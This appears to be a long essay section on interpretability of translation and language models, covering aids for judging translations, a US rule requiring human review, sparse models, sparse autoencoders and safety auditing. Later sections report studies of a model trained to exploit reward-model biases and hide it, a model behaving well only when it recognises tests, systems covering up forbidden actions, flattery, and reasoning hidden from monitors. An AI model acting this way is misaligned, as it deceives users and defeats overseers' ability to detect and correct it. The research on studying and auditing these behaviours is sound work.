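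Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids for judging a translation. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on official Covid-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant judged 20 translations, half of them safe to share and half in need of a bilingual person's review, first unaided and then with one of the aids. One group saw suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish, another read a language model's short assessment of the translation, and a third saw a back-translation into English. The fourth group got a table of questions about the text, such as how long to stay at home, with one answer drawn from the original and one from the back-translation. Answers that differed were marked in colour.

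| Aid | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.89 |
| Language model's assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.11 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.06 |
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.22 |

Guessing would be right half the time. Every aid except highlighting improved decisions significantly. Highlighting probably failed because it marked words in a language the participants could not read. The assessments misled people most often, but participants rated them 4.39 out of five for helpfulness, exactly the same as back-translation and the table of questions. People evidently could not tell from using the assessments how often they had been misled. In an earlier experiment by Zouhar and others, people used machine translation to book a hotel room, and back-translation similarly made them more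 confident without improving the translations.

The table of questions did best, though its lead over back-translation was not significant. It directed participants' attention to facts that could matter to the neighbour and left them to draw their own conclusions. Ki and colleagues took all the errors from a collection of deliberately damaged translations, and natural errors may be harder to catch. Even with help, most groups were better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

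These aids compared the translation with its source or gave an assessment of its quality, but none explained how the translation program worked. The experiments therefore don't show whether such an explanation would have helped, but they do show that people can make better decisions without one. They also suggest that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps people accept more good translations and reject more bad ones, rather than by how much people like it.

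### A legal requirement for human review

American health-care law addresses this problem by requiring a check on the translated text. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and its rules cover patients who know little English. The current rule took effect on 5 July 2024, according to *The Machine Translation Guardrail in Section 1557*, a guide by the translation company Dynamic Language. The rule was still in force on 20 July 2026.

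The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions would usually need this review. A hospital may use unreviewed machine translation for less important text, such as a canteen menu.

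The American rule applies regardless of how the program works or how well it scores on tests, which makes it very different from the House of Lords committee's demand for explanations. A translation is acceptable only once a translator has checked it, whether or not it comes with an explanation, so the hospital is trusting the translator more than the program.

Under the rule, somebody must find and pay a translator, perhaps in the middle of the night. Slator, a trade publication, noted that under an earlier version, hospitals hoping to save money would have to get discounts from the translators who corrected the output. Practice was looser than the rule suggests. In Mehandru and colleagues' survey, which predates the current rule, 17% of the physicians said they used Google Translate about once a month when writing discharge instructions, and another 14% said they used it more often. The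 rule treats all translation programs alike, so using a better one does not reduce the amount of review required.

### Whether a translator must understand

Chen (2023), in *Trust, understanding, and machine translation*, gives a philosophical defense of the demand for a human translator. Chen distinguishes the task of translation, which is complete when the output is grammatical and conveys enough of the source's meaning, from the responsibility of the translator, which includes understanding both languages. People accept that a cash machine processes deposits automatically, but they expect more of whoever handles language, because it is unique to humans and central to their lives. Chen thinks we cannot trust a translator's use of language unless the translator understands it.

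Chen argues that success on translation tasks is not enough to show that a program understands language. When a chatbot passes a test of intelligence, researchers tend to conclude that the test was flawed. To establish that a program understands, people would need a reliable way to follow its inner workings and judge whether they are appropriate. No such method is complete, so Chen concludes that translation should not be fully automated, however good the results. Human editors can make a machine's translation trustworthy because they understand natural language and can be held responsible.

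Chen also predicts that users will not trust programs that lack understanding. This is wrong about how people behave. The readers at Ispra and Oak Ridge recommended a program whose translations were often unintelligible, and Martindale and Carpuat's participants kept trusting one that had just misled them. Chen's argument is more plausible as a claim about when people should trust a translator.

Météo is a problem for that claim too. It did not understand weather, yet people had good reason to rely on its translations of forecasts. Chen accepts that machines do better with technical language, and could add that a translator handled the difficult cases. But if a narrow subject and a good record can justify trust in translated forecasts, understanding is not always necessary. Testing can help show how wide the subject can become before a good record is no longer enough.

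The demand to follow a translator's inner workings also seems too strict. Chen points out that neuroscientists have no general theory of how the brain handles language. Employers judge human translators by their qualifications, samples and past work, which are all evidence about behaviour, and not by examining their brains. Chen could reply that we can infer more from such evidence about people than about programs. Someone who translates a difficult contract well can almost certainly translate a simple letter, because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar ways. A program's abilities may not follow these patterns, and the same language model may translate French superbly but invent religious texts when given Dinka. This is a good reason to test programs more widely than people, and perhaps to look inside them when tests cannot cover enough cases.

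Chen's argument about responsibility is stronger. A patient harmed by a mistranslated dose needs someone to answer for it, and a program cannot do that. But responsibility need not depend on understanding. A hospital could accept liability for its translations even if nobody there knew Chinese, just as it is liable for equipment that its doctors could not build. Compensation would come only after the harm, though, and a translator who reads the instruction before the patient does may prevent it.

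## Language models built to be readable

Employers have to judge a human translator from the outside, but a program's designers could train a network whose parts a person can read, much as people could read Systran's rules. Among today's proposals for understandable AI, this is the closest to rule-based translation.

### Short rules for serious decisions

The best-known argument for readable models concerns courts and hospitals. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to training a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the second model did exactly what the first does, nobody would need the first. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which.

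An explanation that predicts a model's output well may still describe a different calculation from the one the model performs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thought this did not follow, because COMPAS might use only factors correlated with race, such as age, and not race itself.

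She also called it a "myth" that readable models are necessarily less accurate. To find a good one, her group's program searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County in Florida, the search took less than a minute and produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person.

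COMPAS is a slightly awkward example because experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin says, it would probably be readable if the company published it. Her experience with New York's electricity grid is better evidence. There, different methods of predicting failures differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Her team gained more from reading its models, which helped it find and correct mistakes in the data.

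Rudin limited the claim about accuracy mainly to data with "naturally meaningful features", which language lacks. A person's age means the same thing in every row of a table, whereas "pen" means different things in different sentences. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that decision trees and similar models are readable only if their inputs already correspond to human concepts, which text and images do not provide. A decision tree can in principle represent anything, but only by growing too deep for anyone to inspect. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model. Translating hospital discharge instructions seems to be one, since nobody has a short list of rules that does it as well as a neural network.

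### Setting most of the weights to zero

For language, researchers have tried to make the network itself simpler. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks at OpenAI in which most of these connections are missing.

Their models are small Transformers that predict the next piece of a Python program. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. They started with a dense network and kept fewer weights as training went on, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It is hard to spread a concept across many neurons when each has so few connections, so the network does better if it keeps each concept in one place.

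The group then wrote 20 small tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations. For each one, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. Its nodes are single numbers that the network calculates, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. To remove a node, the researchers freeze it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current text. A program learns which nodes it can remove while the model still gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

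The circuit that remains is sufficient for the task by construction. To test whether it is also necessary, the researchers removed only the circuit from the full model, and performance on the task collapsed.

One task, which OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also explains for general readers, is to close a piece of quoted text. Python accepts 'hello' and "hello" but not a mixture, so the model has to remember which mark came first. The circuit does this in two steps:

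1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark and so detects that there is one. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to look and the second to decide what to copy. It carries the type of mark to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching one.

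The attention formula from Bahdanau's translator shows why this works. Suppose that the opening mark gets a score of 5 and four other words get 0 (the numbers are invented). The mark's weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97. If the second neuron is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.97 for a double mark and −0.97 for a single one, and the sign determines the answer.

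The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its two neurons and the parts of the attention head that it uses have 41 edges in all, so a person could trace them all, probably more easily than they could follow most of Systran's rules.

Another circuit led Gao and colleagues to an error they had not been looking for. The model should close a list with two brackets if the list is inside another list, and with one otherwise. The circuit marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list also caused the sparse model to make mistakes.

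Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted text equally well. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense one of the same ability, partly because the chips used for AI multiply large blocks of numbers at once and gain little from scattered zeros. The researchers expect better methods to reduce the computation needed, but think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

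### Whether the circuit belongs to the model

A circuit can be readable and do its task without being what the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was weak on one of three tasks. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The same search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this task correctly more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn it.

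A more ordinary task was to continue sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". Every example used in the search had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by finding the sex of the first person or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works if both are men. In those cases, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have used the first method, but many of the circuits gave that pronoun a probability close to zero.

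A reader who studied one of those circuits would have understood something that the model does not do. Removing nodes can mislead in this way because the search can pick removals whose effects happen to cancel out. Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Averages may be more faithful, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" grew to about 100 nodes when they were used. The evidence for the bracket circuit goes beyond showing that it can do the task on its own, because it also correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model.

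Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules for when that weight matters. A good rule might be that a weight matters after words such as "called" and "shouted". They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of what the model had lost and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

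| Nonzero weights with a successful rule | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably, on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, and the drop between the columns shows that a plausible description can easily fit by luck. But 15% is low by the standards of the translation debate, where anyone who knew French and English could say what each probability in IBM's word table meant. By this measure, the sparse networks are less readable than IBM's program, which critics in 1992 complained nobody could understand. These rules also describe only when a weight matters, so someone still has to work out what the weight does.

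### Letting few neurons act at once

A network can also keep its connections but limit how many neurons are active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons of the kind they studied. For each word, only the eight most active keep their values, and the rest become zero.

Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active in other texts. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% by chance. One neuron responded to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of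 its original probability. They chose these neurons by searching for ones that kept the answer, so Drori's warning applies here too. But when they strongly reversed the neuron for hunger, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely, as their reading of the circuit implied.

The readable model needed eight times as many of these neurons as the equally good dense model. This may be less of a drawback than it seems, because large models already use designs that leave most of their neurons idle at any moment. But the neurons concern simple things like characters' feelings and turns of phrase, and nobody knows whether the method would work as well for a model that has to handle contracts or medical advice.

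### A list of concepts

The largest attempt starts from a vocabulary that people can read. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They work for Guide Labs, the company that makes it. Just before the output, the model has to express its internal state as a sum of concepts, so the score of each possible next word is also a sum:

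score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The model has about 33,000 labelled concepts. A user can see how much each one contributed to a word, and can turn one up or down without retraining the model. Such changes can have side effects. Simply subtracting a concept for publishing made words like "breakpoints" more likely, so the researchers had to add a step that prevents this.

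Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar open models trained on two to 16 times as much computation. Because it had less training, the gap can't be attributed to readability alone. In smaller experiments, the company found that readability reduced performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. But *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey, finds that interpretable designs typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks.

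The penalty may be small because the constraint applies only to the concept module, which contains 4% of the model's parameters. The network beneath it determines which concepts are active, and the design does not make that network's calculations readable. If Steerling-8B used the wrong sense of "pen", a user might see that a concept for writing had contributed, but not why it was active.

Barbiero and colleagues independently tested Steerling-8B and found that its predictions depend on the labelled concepts. They could not say the same of an ordinary language model's written reasoning. But it took about 500 concepts to account for nearly all of a prediction, and keeping only 16, few enough for a person to take in, made the model worse.

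They also trained several small models on children's stories with 623 labelled concepts, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose between. A model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one. Adding a part without labels closed most of the gap. If training put no limits on that part, however, the model relied on it heavily, and changing a concept had only about a third of its former effect. Their own design kept more of that effect and had the lowest perplexity of the readable models, but with the unlabelled part switched off it did about as badly as the model that used only concepts. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim in their summary that such models match opaque ones without any compromise on interpretability.

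### What readability costs this time

The designers of interlinguas also had to choose a list of concepts in advance, and they never found a sufficient one. Steerling-8B addresses this problem by adding about 101,000 unlabelled concepts, which training can use to represent whatever its list leaves out.

No one had to write the list by hand, either. Guide Labs' software collected hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into the 33,000 concepts, and labelled more than a trillion words and word fragments. Systran's dictionary writers could not have done this. But the labels come from other opaque models, which may not apply a concept the way people do. When Barbiero and colleagues gave three models pictures of the same digit in deeper and deeper red, the models often gave different answers about which picture was redder. Two of them sometimes gave a different answer when the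 same pictures were shown in the opposite order.

Nobody chose the concepts in the sparse networks. Restricting a translation system to grammatical phrases had hurt it in 2003, but Gao and colleagues limited only the number of connections, and training determined which ones were kept. This removes the labour that made rule-based translation so expensive, although some of it returns when people interpret the result. Each of the three circuits studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time, and OpenAI says that large parts of its sparse models remain uninterpreted. Language models could do more of this interpretation, as they did for single weights, if people check their descriptions on new text.

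Making a language model readable now mainly requires more computation or reduces the model's ability. So far, these drawbacks have been small only where most of the model stayed unreadable or the task was very simple. Rudin argued that in serious decisions, extra work by analysts and computers is worthwhile to avoid a flawed model. That is easy to accept for a search that takes a minute, but much harder for a language model that needs at least a hundred times the usual computation every time someone uses it. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, perhaps only on a narrow matter such as deception, and reading the sparse model to learn about the dense one. They do not propose replacing the best models with sparse ones.

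## Explaining AI models after training

Sparse models take so much computing power to run that the best language models are dense, and researchers who want to understand dense models have to examine them after training. One way to do this, called mechanistic interpretability, is to look for the internal parts and computations that cause a model's behaviour. In 2025 and 2026, researchers in this field argued about how much of a model they should try to explain, and several leading teams changed their minds.

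### Amodei's case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, made the best-known case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. His first premise is that nobody designs the mechanisms inside a language model. A delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, whereas a language model's developers choose its general design, data and training method, and its mechanisms form during training. When the model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. This contrast is a little too sharp. Systran also did things its developers hadn't intended, although its maintainers could at least find the dictionary entries responsible.

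Amodei infers from this that developers can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. For example, people can trick a model into giving dangerous information in a huge number of ways, and developers learn of each one only when somebody finds it. If developers could see what knowledge the model contained, they might be able to block all the tricks systematically.

Amodei then argues that tests of behaviour are least reliable where they matter most. Training could produce a model that deceives people, and questioning such a model is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. In 2025 he thought there was no solid evidence of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power in realistic conditions, and that interpretability was the most likely way to find any. By the end of 2026, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), AI systems had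 attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This evidence came from the systems' behaviour rather than from interpretability, though Anthropic's interpretability researchers then helped investigate why the systems had acted that way.

Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and found it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how they worked. He would bet on researchers having an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, a scan that reliably finds many kinds of problem in even very advanced models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The powerful systems could therefore arrive years before the scan. Amodei supported restricting chip exports to China partly because a one- or two-year American lead would leave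 time to work on interpretability. He opposed requiring scans by law because nobody yet knew what such a law should require of companies.

Amodei's scan is a test that developers run on the whole model, whereas the House of Lords committee wanted explanations for people affected by a decision. Amodei compared the scan to a hidden exam and warned against training a model directly on the results, because the model could then learn to pass the scan without becoming safer.

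### How a sparse autoencoder works

A scan needs units that a person can read, and single neurons seemed unsuitable. When Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, they found a few neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of words and concepts. They attributed this to superposition, in which each concept is a pattern across several neurons. Because the patterns can overlap, a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

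A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns, or features. Its first half, the encoder, takes the list of numbers *x* that the model has calculated for a word and gives each feature *i* a strength:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights for the neurons and *c*ᵢ is a constant, usually negative, that keeps the feature at zero unless the match is good. The second half, the decoder, has a pattern *d*ᵢ for each feature. It tries to rebuild the original numbers by adding up the patterns in proportion to their strengths:

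*x̂* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss with two terms:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose a model has only two neurons but represents three concepts, with the patterns (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for smallness and (0.6, 0.8) for weather. For some word, the neurons have the values 1.2 and 1.6. This could be weather at strength 2, or French at strength 1.2 together with smallness at strength 1.6. The reconstruction error is zero either way. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 for weather alone and 0.1 × (1.2 + 1.6) = 0.28 for the combination, so training leads to the weather-only reading. An encoder could get this result with weights of (1.2, 1.6) and a constant of −2 for the weather feature, since 1.44 +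 2.56 − 2 = 2. For the pattern of French alone, the sum is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, and because this is negative, the weather feature stays at zero.

The autoencoder's choice of weather depends on the assumption that few concepts are active at a time. A French text about something small would produce the same two numbers, and the autoencoder would wrongly choose weather again. The penalty also distorts the answer slightly. A strength of 1.95 has an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195, for a total loss of 0.1975, which is lower than the perfect reconstruction's 0.20.

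Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating and another for musical genres that express discontent. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Since nobody can label millions of features by hand, another AI model labels them, as in Korznikov and colleagues' study of neurons. Researchers can also amplify a feature. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

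Researchers then began linking features into circuits. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its feature for Dallas activates one for Texas. Texas and "capital" together then lead to Austin. One tool for finding such chains is the transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce what a component of the model does. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes replacing every part of GPT-2, an early language model, with transcoders.

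### Comparisons with simpler methods

If features are the model's concepts, they should work well for detecting those concepts and for changing what the model does. Both tasks have much simpler baselines. A linear probe detects a concept by taking a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, with weights learned from labelled examples. One can steer a model by writing the request in the prompt.

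Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model scored the output on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, for a combined score from 0 to 2. One baseline subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it.

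| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference of averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The detection result improved to about 0.92 when the group picked the feature using labelled examples instead of its description. The autoencoder therefore contained much of the information, but the feature's description didn't lead the group to it. The improved result was still no better than the baselines.

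Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They included conditions in which readable features ought to help, such as having few labelled examples or many wrong labels. The autoencoders sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual tasks, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

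Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had a similar experience, which it describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott note in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Nanda's team thinks it could have learned this far sooner. For months it had measured how well its autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity with a given number of features, without knowing how small the error had to be for any purpose. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

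Simple methods also did well in safety testing before a model's release. Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Lindsey's team used two contrasting prompts to calculate a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model worked, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

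This is a good argument for having access to a model's internals, because the researchers used that access to partly repair behavioural tests that had stopped working. They did so with only a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside the model, so this is a poor argument for needing to understand it.

These comparisons all concern things researchers already knew they wanted to find. Training a probe for deception, for example, requires labelled examples of deception. Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering unexpected things, such as a model's internal representation of whether it knows facts about a person or thing.

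### Searching for a planted flaw

Discovering the unexpected is closer to what Amodei wants a scan to do. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a test of this in which researchers at Anthropic trained a flaw into a model and had colleagues look for it. The model had learned from invented documents that the programs that scored its answers during training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. It learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the flaw.

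Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But the exercise can't show how much the tools helped. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the other three had its weights and its training data, which included the documents about the biases.

A newer tool allowed a better test on the same model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, convert internal activity directly into text. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first takes a list of internal numbers *h* and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and generates an estimate of the numbers. Both are trained to bring the estimate close to the original. The text has the same role as feature strengths in a sparse autoencoder,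 but it doesn't limit researchers to a fixed list of concepts.

The text could meet that goal without being true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the text that had produced each list of numbers. They then penalised the first copy for straying too far from that way of writing. The second copy could recover about 30–40% of the variation in the numbers after the initial stage, and 60–80% by the end.

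The researchers had AI agents use the tool to investigate the model with the planted flaw. These agents found the root cause more often than agents using other methods, and they could do so without the training data. This removes the main doubt about the 2025 exercise, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

The descriptions also include made-up details. When a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king the text doesn't mention. Like a hallucinated translation, a false description reads as fluently as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

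Researchers tested some descriptions of a model's activity by editing them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description of its activity already mentioned a rabbit and carrots. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, converted both versions of the description back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the change worked only about half the time.

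The most useful case involved a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was picking up on slight, misleading clues that the user was a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They had traced an error to the part responsible, as Wilks had wanted people to be able to do, though the faulty part was in the data.

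Other readings are harder to check. The tool often indicates that a model has taken a conversation for a test even though the model's output doesn't mention it, but there is no independent record to confirm this. The researchers could only confirm that such readings were more common in tests than in real use and became rarer when the tests were more realistic.

### How much is worth explaining

Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is a mistake to try to explain models neuron by neuron. They see a language model as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. Its behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. They also argue that an explanation a person can use has to fit into about a paragraph, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If a description that short could capture what the model does, the model would not have needed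 to be so large. Any usable explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Critics also point to the poor track record of attempts to explain AI models after training. In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, Google DeepMind needed months to find the parts of its model Chinchilla involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

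A model's size is a convincing reason to doubt that a short explanation could cover everything it does. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an explanation of one output, which may depend on a small part of the model. Systran's printout saved its maintainers hours, though it never described the whole system. Hendrycks and Hiscott still favor looking inside models. They object to starting from the smallest parts and prefer to study and control patterns of activity across many neurons, which is roughly what Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5.

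Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and one of the researchers behind *AxBench*, replied to several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He answers those who think understanding is impossible by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is encouraging, but weather is hard to predict even though its physical laws are well known. He compares those who think engineers can do without theory to epidemiologists who claim not to need genetics.

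Other sceptics cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods using more computation eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. Translation is an obvious example, since neural networks overtook the systems to which researchers had added syntax. The sceptics reason that if interpretability leads people to build special fixes into models, more computation will make those fixes obsolete too.

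Potts denies that what people learn from interpretability has to take this form. His example is how Transformers keep track of word order. Researchers studied the early method, found its limitations and designed more general methods, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. More computation alone would not have fixed the early method, and the new methods contain no human knowledge about language.

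One can go further than Potts, because Sutton's lesson is about making systems more capable, and an auditor has a different aim. The lesson may still apply to the auditor's tools. The designers of sparse autoencoders decided in advance that an explanation should be a short sum of features, while natural language autoencoders leave much more to training and computation. Natural language autoencoders have so far been more useful for auditing, but they are themselves opaque.

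Potts makes his largest concession on safety. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit responsible for the flattery. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. But flattery is a favourable case for testing because it is visible in the output. Sonnet 4.5's 0% score suggests that, for some problems, such tests had almost begun to fail.

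Nanda and colleagues based a research programme on this sort of caution. They gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks, partly because the errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. Another obstacle is that networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to tell what the part did. They now start from a problem that matters for safety and choose a "proxy task" that tests whether a method works on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes, and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a limited period, ideally two weeks, but should then find a task to check what they think they have learned.

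The task can itself test understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model behaves deceptively should be able to predict the smallest change to the prompt that will stop it. Nanda and colleagues admit that a badly chosen task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made up of such cases but miss any real deceptive strategy.

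Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each attempt gives a little information and may mislead, whereas a debugger shows the program's full state and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Seeing the full state matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be acting well because it is well trained or because it recognises a test. Gao also thought the ambitious work was progressing, because researchers were finding simpler circuits and testing them more rigorously.

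The two sides mostly disagree about how to measure such progress. Nanda and colleagues call full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and don't want it to stop, but they would judge it by success on practical tasks. Drori's circuits, which are small and accurate but unfaithful, support their view. But judging by practical tasks favors methods that already work, and Gao's debugger might not be useful until it was nearly complete.

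### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had been the main centre of the ambitious programme to explain models fully by breaking them down into parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from this goal over the previous year and towards work that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, along with basic research on how models represent and generalise what they learn. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce.

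The work was urgent mainly because watching models from the outside may become less effective. Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other reason was the growing number of incidents to investigate. Investigators often need to know what was happening inside a model when it acted, or which part of the situation prompted the action.

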